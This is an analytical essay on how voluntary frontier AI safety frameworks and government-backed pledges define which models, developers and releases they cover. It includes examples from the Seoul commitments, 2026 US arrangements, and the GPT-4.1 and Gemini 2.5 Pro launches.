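# Where to draw coverage boundaries in voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks

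## What a coverage boundary is and how it can fail

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that trains AI models promises to test its most capable models for severe dangers, and to apply safeguards when the tests find them. "Frontier" models are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the testing nonprofit METR. Companies started writing these frameworks voluntarily, though laws have since begun to borrow from them.

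The core of most frameworks is a promise to test a model, compare the results with a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability described in advance), and add safeguards if the model has reached it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Such a model needs security controls against theft, and safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it to outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the industry body to which six of the large developers belong, describes a further check of whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or train it further. Developers then usually publish some account of the results, often in a system card, the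 report that accompanies a new model. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, though all twelve had safeguards of some kind for deployment.

A safety framework's promises mean little until one knows which developers, models and releases they apply to. The rule that settles this is called the coverage boundary. Each framework needs one because a large developer produces many versions of its models. It saves copies throughout training, distils small models from big ones, and ships updates with new features. OpenAI's deeper tests can include laboratory studies and attacks by outside experts, and no company will do that for every saved copy.

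### Three questions

Deciding which developers a framework covers is trivial when one company writes it for itself, but harder when several developers share a set of commitments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises against using the customary measures of company size. A headcount test would miss small firms with influential models (the report's example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek) and include huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

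OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally, plus updates and distilled models that turn out unexpectedly capable. It sets no numerical threshold for what counts as a "frontier" model, which leaves a good deal to judgement.

A coverage boundary determines which release modes a framework covers and at what point in a model's life. The same model can be available only to its developer's staff, to a few customers as a preview, to everyone, or as open weights that anyone can download and modify. Under OpenAI's framework, switching from one mode to another, such as by releasing the weights, can trigger a new assessment even though the model has not changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires periodic risk reports on all publicly deployed models, but on internal models only where Anthropic has determined that they could pose certain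 risks well beyond those it has already reported on.

Broad coverage on one of these questions does not make up for narrow coverage on another. For example, a framework might cover every model above a very low compute threshold, but if its commitments begin at public release, they would not apply to a model the developer keeps internal.

### Proxies and their two errors

People who draw coverage boundaries care about danger, but nobody can measure it directly, least of all in a model that does not exist yet. So they use something measurable that tends to go with it. The usual choice in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (the European Union uses it). The main alternatives are revenue, spending, test scores, user numbers and whether a model is released.

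Compute is appealing largely because of timing. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can get test results only once the model exists and can learn its impact only after release. A boundary based on user numbers therefore cannot trigger a test before launch. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that compute is easy to calculate, that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it, and that it rises with cost, so a threshold mostly exempts small developers. They concede that capability tests and risk estimates track danger better, but argue that both come too late and are too hard to carry out to serve as a first filter.

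Any proxy will cover some harmless models, whose developers then pay for unnecessary tests, and miss some dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler accept that compute makes both errors. Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models but also cover more harmless ones, and raising it would do the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a better proxy, or a second one alongside the first.

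The right balance between missed models and wasted tests depends on how serious each error is, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that people differ in which they will tolerate. For harms on the scale of OpenAI's definition, one missed model could outweigh many wasted tests, which favors a low threshold. But the threshold can be set too low. The same paper warns that start-ups unable to afford even a light audit might give up on launching products, and that a surge in demand can encourage auditors to rush out poor work.

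Proxies also become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of the computing power used in pre-training, the first and traditionally largest phase of training, which early rules relied on. Since then, reinforcement learning (a later phase of training) and the computing power a model uses while it runs have both become more important, but *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that existing compute thresholds still don't count the latter. Using release as the trigger for coverage has a similar weakness. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this trigger to product regulation, where duties begin when a product enters the market. That makes sense for a product like a toaster, which is harmless in the warehouse, but an AI model can do a great deal of work and cause some harm inside the company that built it.

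### Joining two tests

Adding a second proxy helps only if the boundary joins the two correctly, with "and" or with "or". In an invented example, a boundary applies a compute test and a developer-revenue test to ten models. Six models pass the compute test, five pass the revenue test, and four pass both. The boundary covers four models if it requires high compute *and* high revenue, but 6 + 5 − 4 = 7 if it requires high compute *or* high revenue. The three extra models are two high-compute models from low-revenue developers and one low-compute model from a high-revenue developer.

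The choice between "and" and "or" also affects how easily a developer can avoid coverage. With "and", a developer can stay below either threshold, so it can train as large a model as it likes if its revenue stays low, whereas with "or" it has to stay below both. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests an "or" design for a similar reason, with one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks, any of which would be enough. That would cover a specialised model that scores poorly on general benchmarks but is dangerous in one field. However, each added test also brings in more harmless models.

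### Gap, arbitrage and perverse incentive

A *gap* is a risky model, developer or release that no coverage boundary includes. For example, a small biotechnology company that has never published a framework might train a model on virus genomes with a thousandth of the compute of a leading chatbot. The model would be far too small to meet anyone's compute threshold. Nobody would have promised to check whether it can help design a pathogen, even though nobody had evaded a commitment.

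*Arbitrage* means changing the form or place of an activity to move it outside a boundary while keeping its substance the same. For example, if a framework counts compute per training run, a developer could train a model to just under the threshold, declare the run finished, and start a "new" run from the saved model. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists more general versions, such as shifting functions across organisational or national borders and replacing a regulated practice with a similar but less visible one. The paper treats these as rational adaptations by firms under competitive pressure, not as pathologies. That seems the right assumption for drawing boundaries, since it does not require developers to be malicious.

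Heim and Koessler rate compute as hard to circumvent, because a developer that trains with less of it will generally get a weaker and so less risky model. *Beyond Training*, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to reach frontier capability below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. This only partly contradicts Heim and Koessler, because their claim holds for a given architecture and training method, and the four techniques change the method. Compute is therefore a less robust proxy when methods change quickly, as they do in AI.

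A boundary creates a *perverse incentive* when it rewards behaviour that makes safety worse. For example, if a framework requires expensive safeguards only for models whose tests reveal a dangerous ability, a manager who gives the testers two days instead of two months is more likely to launch without paying for safeguards, because the testers are less likely to find such an ability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the same worry about thresholds based on risk estimates, which may encourage developers to produce artificially low estimates.

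### What a threshold costs

Coverage is expensive, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that legal thresholds could make it less attractive for companies to release models within their scope. An invented example shows how. A developer can train its next model to just below a compute threshold or a little past it. Going past would add $3 million to the model's value. It would also bring $5 million of obligations in testing, security and reporting. Crossing therefore loses the developer $2 million, and it stops just below. It would do the same for any improvement worth less than $5 million. (Banking, where size thresholds have a longer record, has better evidence than AI on how often firms really behave this way.)

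This may not be a problem if the smaller model really is safer. But a model slightly below the threshold is about as dangerous as one slightly above it, and the developer has promised no tests for the one below. The developer also still wants its $3 million. If it can get the money by letting the model use more computing at run time, which the threshold does not count, the public gets the more capable model without the tests.

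A framework could instead split the obligation into two steps. Crossing the compute threshold would trigger only the tests, which cost $1 million. The developer would have to spend the remaining $4 million, on safeguards and security, only if the tests showed that the model had reached a capability threshold.

| Developer's gain from crossing (invented figures) | Tests find no dangerous ability | Tests find a dangerous ability |
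|---|---|---|
| All obligations at once | 3 − 5 = −$2 million | 3 − 5 = −$2 million |
| Two steps | 3 − 1 = +$2 million | 3 − 1 − 4 = −$2 million |

If the developer puts the probability of a dangerous result at *p*, crossing under the two-step rule is worth 3 − 1 − 4*p* million dollars on average, which is positive whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 10%, crossing is worth $1.6 million, so the developer crosses. The boundary now discourages only improvements worth less than $1.4 million, down from $5 million. Heim and Koessler recommend roughly this arrangement, in which compute determines who gets scrutiny and the findings help determine which safeguards apply.

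The split leaves two problems. A developer that expects its model to fail the tests (*p* above one half) still stays below the threshold, even though its model is the one most worth testing. And because $4 million now depends on the test result, a developer that grades its own tests has a financial incentive to find nothing.

### When the covered party draws the boundary

The developer of a voluntary framework writes and interprets the coverage boundary and can change it afterwards, whereas legislators write a law's boundary and regulators and courts interpret it. When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI's own leaders, makes the final decision. At Anthropic, a designated staff member makes the judgement calls on interpretation. That officer and the chief executive propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting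 a separate oversight trust. Anthropic has limited its discretion in one respect by requiring its risk reports to cover any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Letting companies alone decide whether a rule covers them has a poor precedent. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that this may lead to "widespread null compliance", in which companies conclude that the rule does not apply to them and outsiders cannot show otherwise.

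Developers also often redraw their boundaries. Anthropic brought five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its model Astra came near the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development if a model reached that threshold, until it had specified adequate safeguards. Although OpenAI also wrote in that version that it expected to update the document before any model got that far, a developer is most tempted to weaken a rule when it is about to take effect.

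Because proxies become outdated, a boundary that its developer can revise in weeks has an advantage over one that requires legislation to change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI judged Anthropic's February rewrite on the principle that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes and has promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. Outsiders can therefore see changes to the boundary, but can't block them.

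OpenAI now uses two coverage boundaries. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes safeguards for models covered by the European Union's AI Act, and legislators decided which models those are. OpenAI keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires, and still decides which models that framework covers.

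## Pledges made with governments: who signs and what "frontier" means

Developers have also made joint safety pledges that governments negotiated or hosted. A joint pledge needs one coverage boundary for several companies. In practice, this consists of a list of signatories and a sentence defining which of their models are covered. The main examples are the commitments companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024, and two arrangements with the Trump administration from August and September 2026.

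### The 2023 and 2024 definitions

Seven companies made the July 2023 commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The scope clause in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits model-specific promises to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as models that a new one would have to beat.

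That clause limits most of the concrete promises (full text in Digital Watch, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, 2023). The companies promised red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and public reports only for major public releases within scope. The same limit applies to their promises to protect unreleased weights, pay outsiders for finding flaws, and mark AI-made images and audio. For other models, they made only more general promises, such as sharing information and researching bias and privacy.

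The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means current as of July 2023, the named models set a fixed bar, and the commitments permanently cover anything better than GPT-4. If it means current at the time of each release, the bar rises whenever someone releases a better model. The "e.g." before the list suggests the second reading, since it presents the named models as examples.

Either way, the pledges did not cover a model that only equalled GPT-4, as Tim Fist, a fellow at a Washington think tank, pointed out that month in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). To Fist, they also seemed to exclude specialised models without GPT-4's breadth. He thought those models were important too, but considered it nearly impossible to get pledges from everyone able to build one.

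A second group of companies signed in September, with a different scope clause. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the most advanced model the same company has produced. This makes sense for companies behind the leaders, which could have signed the July wording without having to test any models. But it leaves a gap, because the comparison includes models the company has produced but not released. A company could train a very strong model, keep it in-house, and sell a smaller one distilled from it. The smaller model would be outside the pledge, however dangerous it was, because it would be weaker than the company's best.

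Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in May 2024. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that only matches the most advanced ones is now covered. The duties also begin earlier, since signatories are to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

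### What happens when the frontier moves

The definitions are easier to compare if we treat capability as if it were a single number, with *c* for the capability of a new model and *F* for that of the best model already out when the new one appears. The July 2023 rule, read as a moving bar, covers the new model if *c* > *F*, and the Seoul rule covers it if *c* ≥ *F*. The September 2023 rule replaces *F* with the capability of the company's own best model.

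Let *D* be the level at which a model becomes dangerous. A good rule would cover every model with *c* ≥ *D*, but the Seoul definition leaves out dangerous models with *D* ≤ *c* < *F*. There are no such models while the leading models are below *D*. Once the leading models pass *D*, the range of dangerous levels left uncovered widens with each advance they make.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that in February 2025 OpenAI judged that, before safeguards, models like deep research, its agent that searches the web and writes reports, were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Suppose a Seoul signatory had a model of the same ability, and that this was about as good as models got that month. Under the Seoul commitments, the company would have had to assess the model's risks if it released it then, but not if it waited until August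 2026. The model would help novices just as much in August 2026, but it would no longer be covered because newer models, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had moved the frontier well beyond it.

| Rule | Covers the model if released in February 2025? | In August 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, fixed bar (better than GPT-4) | Yes | Yes |
| July 2023, moving bar | No, a tie is not enough | No |
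| Seoul 2024 | Yes | No |

The Seoul signatories also promised to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. Every reference to models in the Seoul text means frontier models only, so signatories do not have to compare a lagging model, such as the August 2026 release, with the thresholds.

The fixed bar does better in the table, but it has the opposite fault of covering too many models. By 2026 many cheap, harmless models were better than GPT-4, and a rule that covers all of them requires a lot of unnecessary testing.

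An older model with no safeguards may still be the best one an attacker can get, because the leading developers put safeguards on their stronger models. This weakens an otherwise reasonable argument for no longer covering older models, which is that one more source of help adds little danger if people can already get the same help from a stronger model. Meta uses somewhat similar reasoning in its framework, where thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define dangerous abilities against baselines that don't change as newer models come out. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measuring it against a world without generative AI.

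Relative definitions also direct testing to models whose abilities nobody has seen before, and they stay current as models improve. These advantages mattered a good deal in 2023, when developers had no agreed description of a dangerous model to use instead.

Moving thresholds can also reward the company that releases second. Suppose two companies finish equally capable models in the same week. Under the moving version of the July 2023 rule, the first to release must red-team its model, but the second need not, because its model only equals one that is already out. Seoul's "match or exceed" wording removes this problem, although a developer could still avoid coverage by waiting until a rival has a more capable model. Any company seems unlikely to hold back a valuable model for months to save on testing, so the incentive probably matters only in close races.

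### The unpublished testing framework

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Unlike the earlier pledges, the order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability in cyberattack and defence. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model still in development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help to choose those partners.

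The law firm Ropes & Gray's alert *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework.

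*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. Outsiders know about its scope only through leaks. It reportedly covers models that are closed (their weights are not public), state of the art, and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either of the last two terms.

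If the reports are right, a model must meet all three conditions to be covered, and open-weight models fail the first. That would exclude releases from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Nolan describes as the ones that worry Washington most. A developer could also avoid review by publishing its model's weights, after which nobody can withdraw the model. Some open-weight developers, however, fear the exemption will lead customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

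The NSA's test improves on the 2023 and Seoul definitions by measuring a danger directly. A model good enough at hacking stays covered however far its rivals advance, provided the NSA keeps the same threshold. The reported requirement that a model be state of the art would remove this advantage, because a model could lose coverage once its rivals overtook it. The test also covers only hacking. Under the order, a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, though officials may have widened the scope since.

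### Voluntary testing or licensing

Ten days after the order, the government used stronger tools. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, laws meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, to direct Anthropic to halt foreign use of its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) covers this episode. OpenAI, at the government's request, at first limited the release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

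A secret boundary makes the review work like a licence for companies with a lot to lose, including on models that officials never meant to cover. Suppose a developer would lose $50 million from a 30-day delay, and $1 billion if the government pulled its model after launch (both figures are invented). It would do better to submit the model if skipping the review would raise the chance of a withdrawal by more than 5 percentage points (50 ÷ 1,000). If the boundary were published, a developer whose model was plainly outside it could put that chance near zero. If the boundary were secret, the developer would have to guess, and submitting would be safer.

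Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar complaint in Nolan, predicting something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

The administration says the framework is voluntary, and on the legal question it has a point. The June order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, and in it Trump states a policy of working with industry while refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The action against Anthropic came more than seven weeks before officials finished the framework, so it cannot have been a punishment for refusing to take part. But it shows what the government can do to a model it dislikes,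 and a developer deciding whether to volunteer has good reason to consider that.

An advantage of flexible scope is that it can keep up as models change. Microsoft prefers qualitative capability thresholds in its framework for a similar reason, because the understanding of frontier risk is still at an early stage. Secret tests are also harder to game. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train models to score just under the threshold, and attackers would learn which techniques the government fears. Developers may ask in advance whether a model counts, which makes the secrecy less of a problem for them.

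These reasons justify keeping the test questions secret and the threshold adjustable, but they do not explain why the public cannot know whether the framework covers open-weight models or models dangerous in biology. Nolan reported that even companies working with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model, so the option of asking for a ruling has not settled the question for everyone in the industry. In mid-October, Conner still listed the framework's coverage as an open question, along with who had a copy of it.

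### The September 2026 Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

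1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as deployment, and that keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

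The Accord goes further on timing than the 2023 commitments, which called for red-teaming only for public releases. Neither Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes the terms at length, nor Mascellino reports a definition of "frontier model". According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the terms fill a single page, which leaves little room for one.

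Without a definition of "frontier", each signatory decides which models to put under the four layers. The external auditor might not correct a bad choice, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company that left a dangerous model out of its controls could still get a clean report on its other models.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described it as a start, and the companies agreed to keep meeting to work out standards, which could in time include a definition of "frontier". Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the Accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive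 step towards self-regulation, but noted that it leaves some questions unanswered.

### Coverage by signature

Whatever "frontier" means, a pledge covers only the developers that join it.

| Pledge | Who joined | Which models | Some developers that did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7 companies | More powerful than the current frontier | Alibaba, Mistral AI, xAI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Match or exceed the most advanced | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI |
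| US testing framework, August 2026 | No published list | Reportedly closed, state of the art and a security risk | Unknown |
| Accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | No reported definition | Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Moonshot AI |

Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three pledges that have public lists.

In 2023 there was a good case for defining coverage by who had signed. Fist observed in the CNAS commentary that the seven companies, though few, included most of those with the expertise and supercomputers to build a frontier model. But a list of names goes out of date, as a compute threshold does. By August 2026 the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were, in Nolan's words, "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". None of the three had signed at Seoul or was among the twelve developers with published frameworks that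 METR counted in December 2025.

Signing does not guarantee that a company will publish a framework, either. The Seoul signatories promised to publish one by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. METR's list of twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025 included ten of the original sixteen signatories, plus Magic and Nvidia. The six missing signatories were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the total number of signatories as twenty, so at least eight had no framework about ten months after the deadline.

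All six of the Accord's signatories already had their own frameworks, so it did not bring in any developer that had previously promised nothing. Any gain in safety has to come from stricter promises by the same companies, such as the external audits. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the Accord, but both have frameworks and signed at Seoul, so their absence leaves a smaller gap than DeepSeek's.

A signatory can also stop taking part, a weakness these pledges share with the voluntary supervision of American investment banks before 2008. And when researchers leave a signatory to build models elsewhere, its pledge does not cover their new company. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and three other senior researchers left to found a start-up called Discovery Loop, with computing resources from Google's parent company for at least its first year. If Discovery Loop trains a frontier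 model, Google's signatures will not cover it.

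## Launches without a safety report: GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In spring 2025 Google and OpenAI each released a strong new model without a system card. Both companies had signed the White House and Seoul pledges, but neither accepted that it owed the public a report on launch day. OpenAI justified the omission by saying that it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, and Google by calling the Gemini 2.5 Pro release experimental.

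### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, with two smaller versions called mini and nano. At first it offered them only through its API, the interface that lets programmers build a model into their own software. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* advertised them as better than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board". The programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-4.1 had already been available for two weeks as an anonymous preview called Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies.

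OpenAI told reporters that it would not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, include o3 and o4-mini. They did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a safety report two days after GPT-4.1.

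The launch post compared GPT-4.1 with models that were already out, and the results were mixed:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |

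GPT-4.1 led on this coding test but was well behind the reasoning models in science and mathematics, so whether it was a frontier model depends on which abilities count. The Seoul definition requires a model to match or exceed the most advanced ones but doesn't specify which abilities to compare. OpenAI's answer is defensible if the definition refers to overall ability, but doubtful if leading in one field is enough. If the July 2023 pledge set a fixed bar at GPT-4, GPT-4.1 was clearly covered.

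If a company has tested a model and found it below every capability threshold, it can reasonably expect a second model to be below them too, provided the second is weaker in every dangerous field. OpenAI's position relies on this argument, but scoring lower on "many benchmarks" does not establish that a model is weaker in every dangerous field. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level that would have blocked its release. OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and without a report nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

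The argument also covers only what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work. Some evidence on safeguards came a month later. On 14 May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying customers and made GPT-4.1 mini the default small model for everyone, including free users. It also opened a website called the Safety Evaluations Hub. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quoted OpenAI as saying the site shows "a subset" of its safety results. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 at resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). It scored only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, behind both GPT-4o-mini and the much more capable o3. A weaker model can thus be easier to misuse than a stronger one. The scores VentureBeat listed also covered factual accuracy and obedience to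 instructions, but not help with weapons.

OpenAI had published a system card for an earlier model, GPT-4.5, which it released in February as a "research preview". In the card, OpenAI (2025) reported finding no significant increase in risk over existing models. In the GPT-4.1 launch post, OpenAI announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API in July because GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many key abilities at much lower cost. Programmers who replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 were therefore moving to a model that had no system card.

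Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington think tank, objected that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. Her comments appear in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article about the new version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published the day after the launch of GPT-4.1. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further for a particular purpose. He granted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary. In comments quoted by CyberScoop, he also thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off.

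### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google could not have used OpenAI's argument, because when it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, it claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published nothing about safety testing that day. On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

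The next day Gemini's head of product gave another reason, telling the technology site TechCrunch that there was no model card (Google's term for a system card) because Google considered the release "experimental". *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, notes that anyone could already use the model for free.

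Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. By then it was calling the model a "preview", although PauseAI describes the two versions as essentially the same. Kevin Bankston, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the card "meager". He suggested that it was late because Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", and promised a technical report with the final version and a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that reporting once per family would leave out fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original.

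On 28 April Google amended the card to mention outside testers, without naming them. A longer report followed in late June. The dispute resumed on 29 August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable for every future release, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) also rejected the idea that an "experimental" label removes a developer's duties once a model is open to everyone.

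Google answered that it was honouring its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5. The company told TIME that it gave the institute the model only after the March release.

Nolan and Kahn thought Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly fell within Google's White House pledge to report on major public releases. They also cited the Seoul commitments and a 2023 G7 code of conduct. But none of the passages they quote sets a deadline, so a model card published three weeks after release arguably satisfies all of them. PauseAI accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of the Seoul promise to assess models before deployment, and of explicitly breaking the promise to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in testing.

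The charge about outsiders is stronger, because Google did not answer direct questions about the institute in April. The other charge is hard to judge, because Google says it tested the model in time, and without a report on launch day, outsiders cannot tell whether the testing was late or only the publication.

Critics also complained about other companies' reports that spring. OpenAI had published the system card for its deep research agent weeks after launch, and critics found Meta's card for Llama 4 about as thin as Google's.

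### Current rules for new versions and previews

Google and Meta have both rewritten their frameworks since then. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from 17 April 2026, and version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from 7 April. Both describe when a new version of a model requires new tests, and treat some small releases differently.

Google promises a "critical capability assessment" before it first deploys a new frontier model outside the company. The assessment measures how close the model is to the framework's capability thresholds. Google counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A later version requires another full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting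 the model's risks.

Google runs a lighter check when it finishes a round of post-training, the training that follows the foundational run. The check considers the version's origin, size, performance on general benchmarks, and whether it handles images or sound as well as text. Google may add quick automated tests for dangerous abilities.

Meta distinguishes five release modes:

- internal deployment, to its own staff;
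- limited deployment, of a final version to vetted outsiders;
- controlled deployment, to a small percentage of a product's users before everyone gets the model;
- closed release, widely in Meta's products but without the weights;
- open release, with the weights.

It promises a public "preparedness report", its equivalent of a system card, for closed and open releases of frontier models.

| | Google | Meta |
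|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | Full assessment before first external deployment | Risk assessment before deployment, and a public report for a closed or open release |
| Later version | Full assessment if abilities rise materially and Google thinks this could undermine its case for accepting the risk | New report after a significant update with substantially more compute, if the model crosses a risk threshold, or if significant changes materially raise dangerous abilities |
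| Baseline for comparison | Last version that had a full assessment | For compute, last version with a published report; for abilities, none stated |
| Who decides | The "appropriate governance function" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
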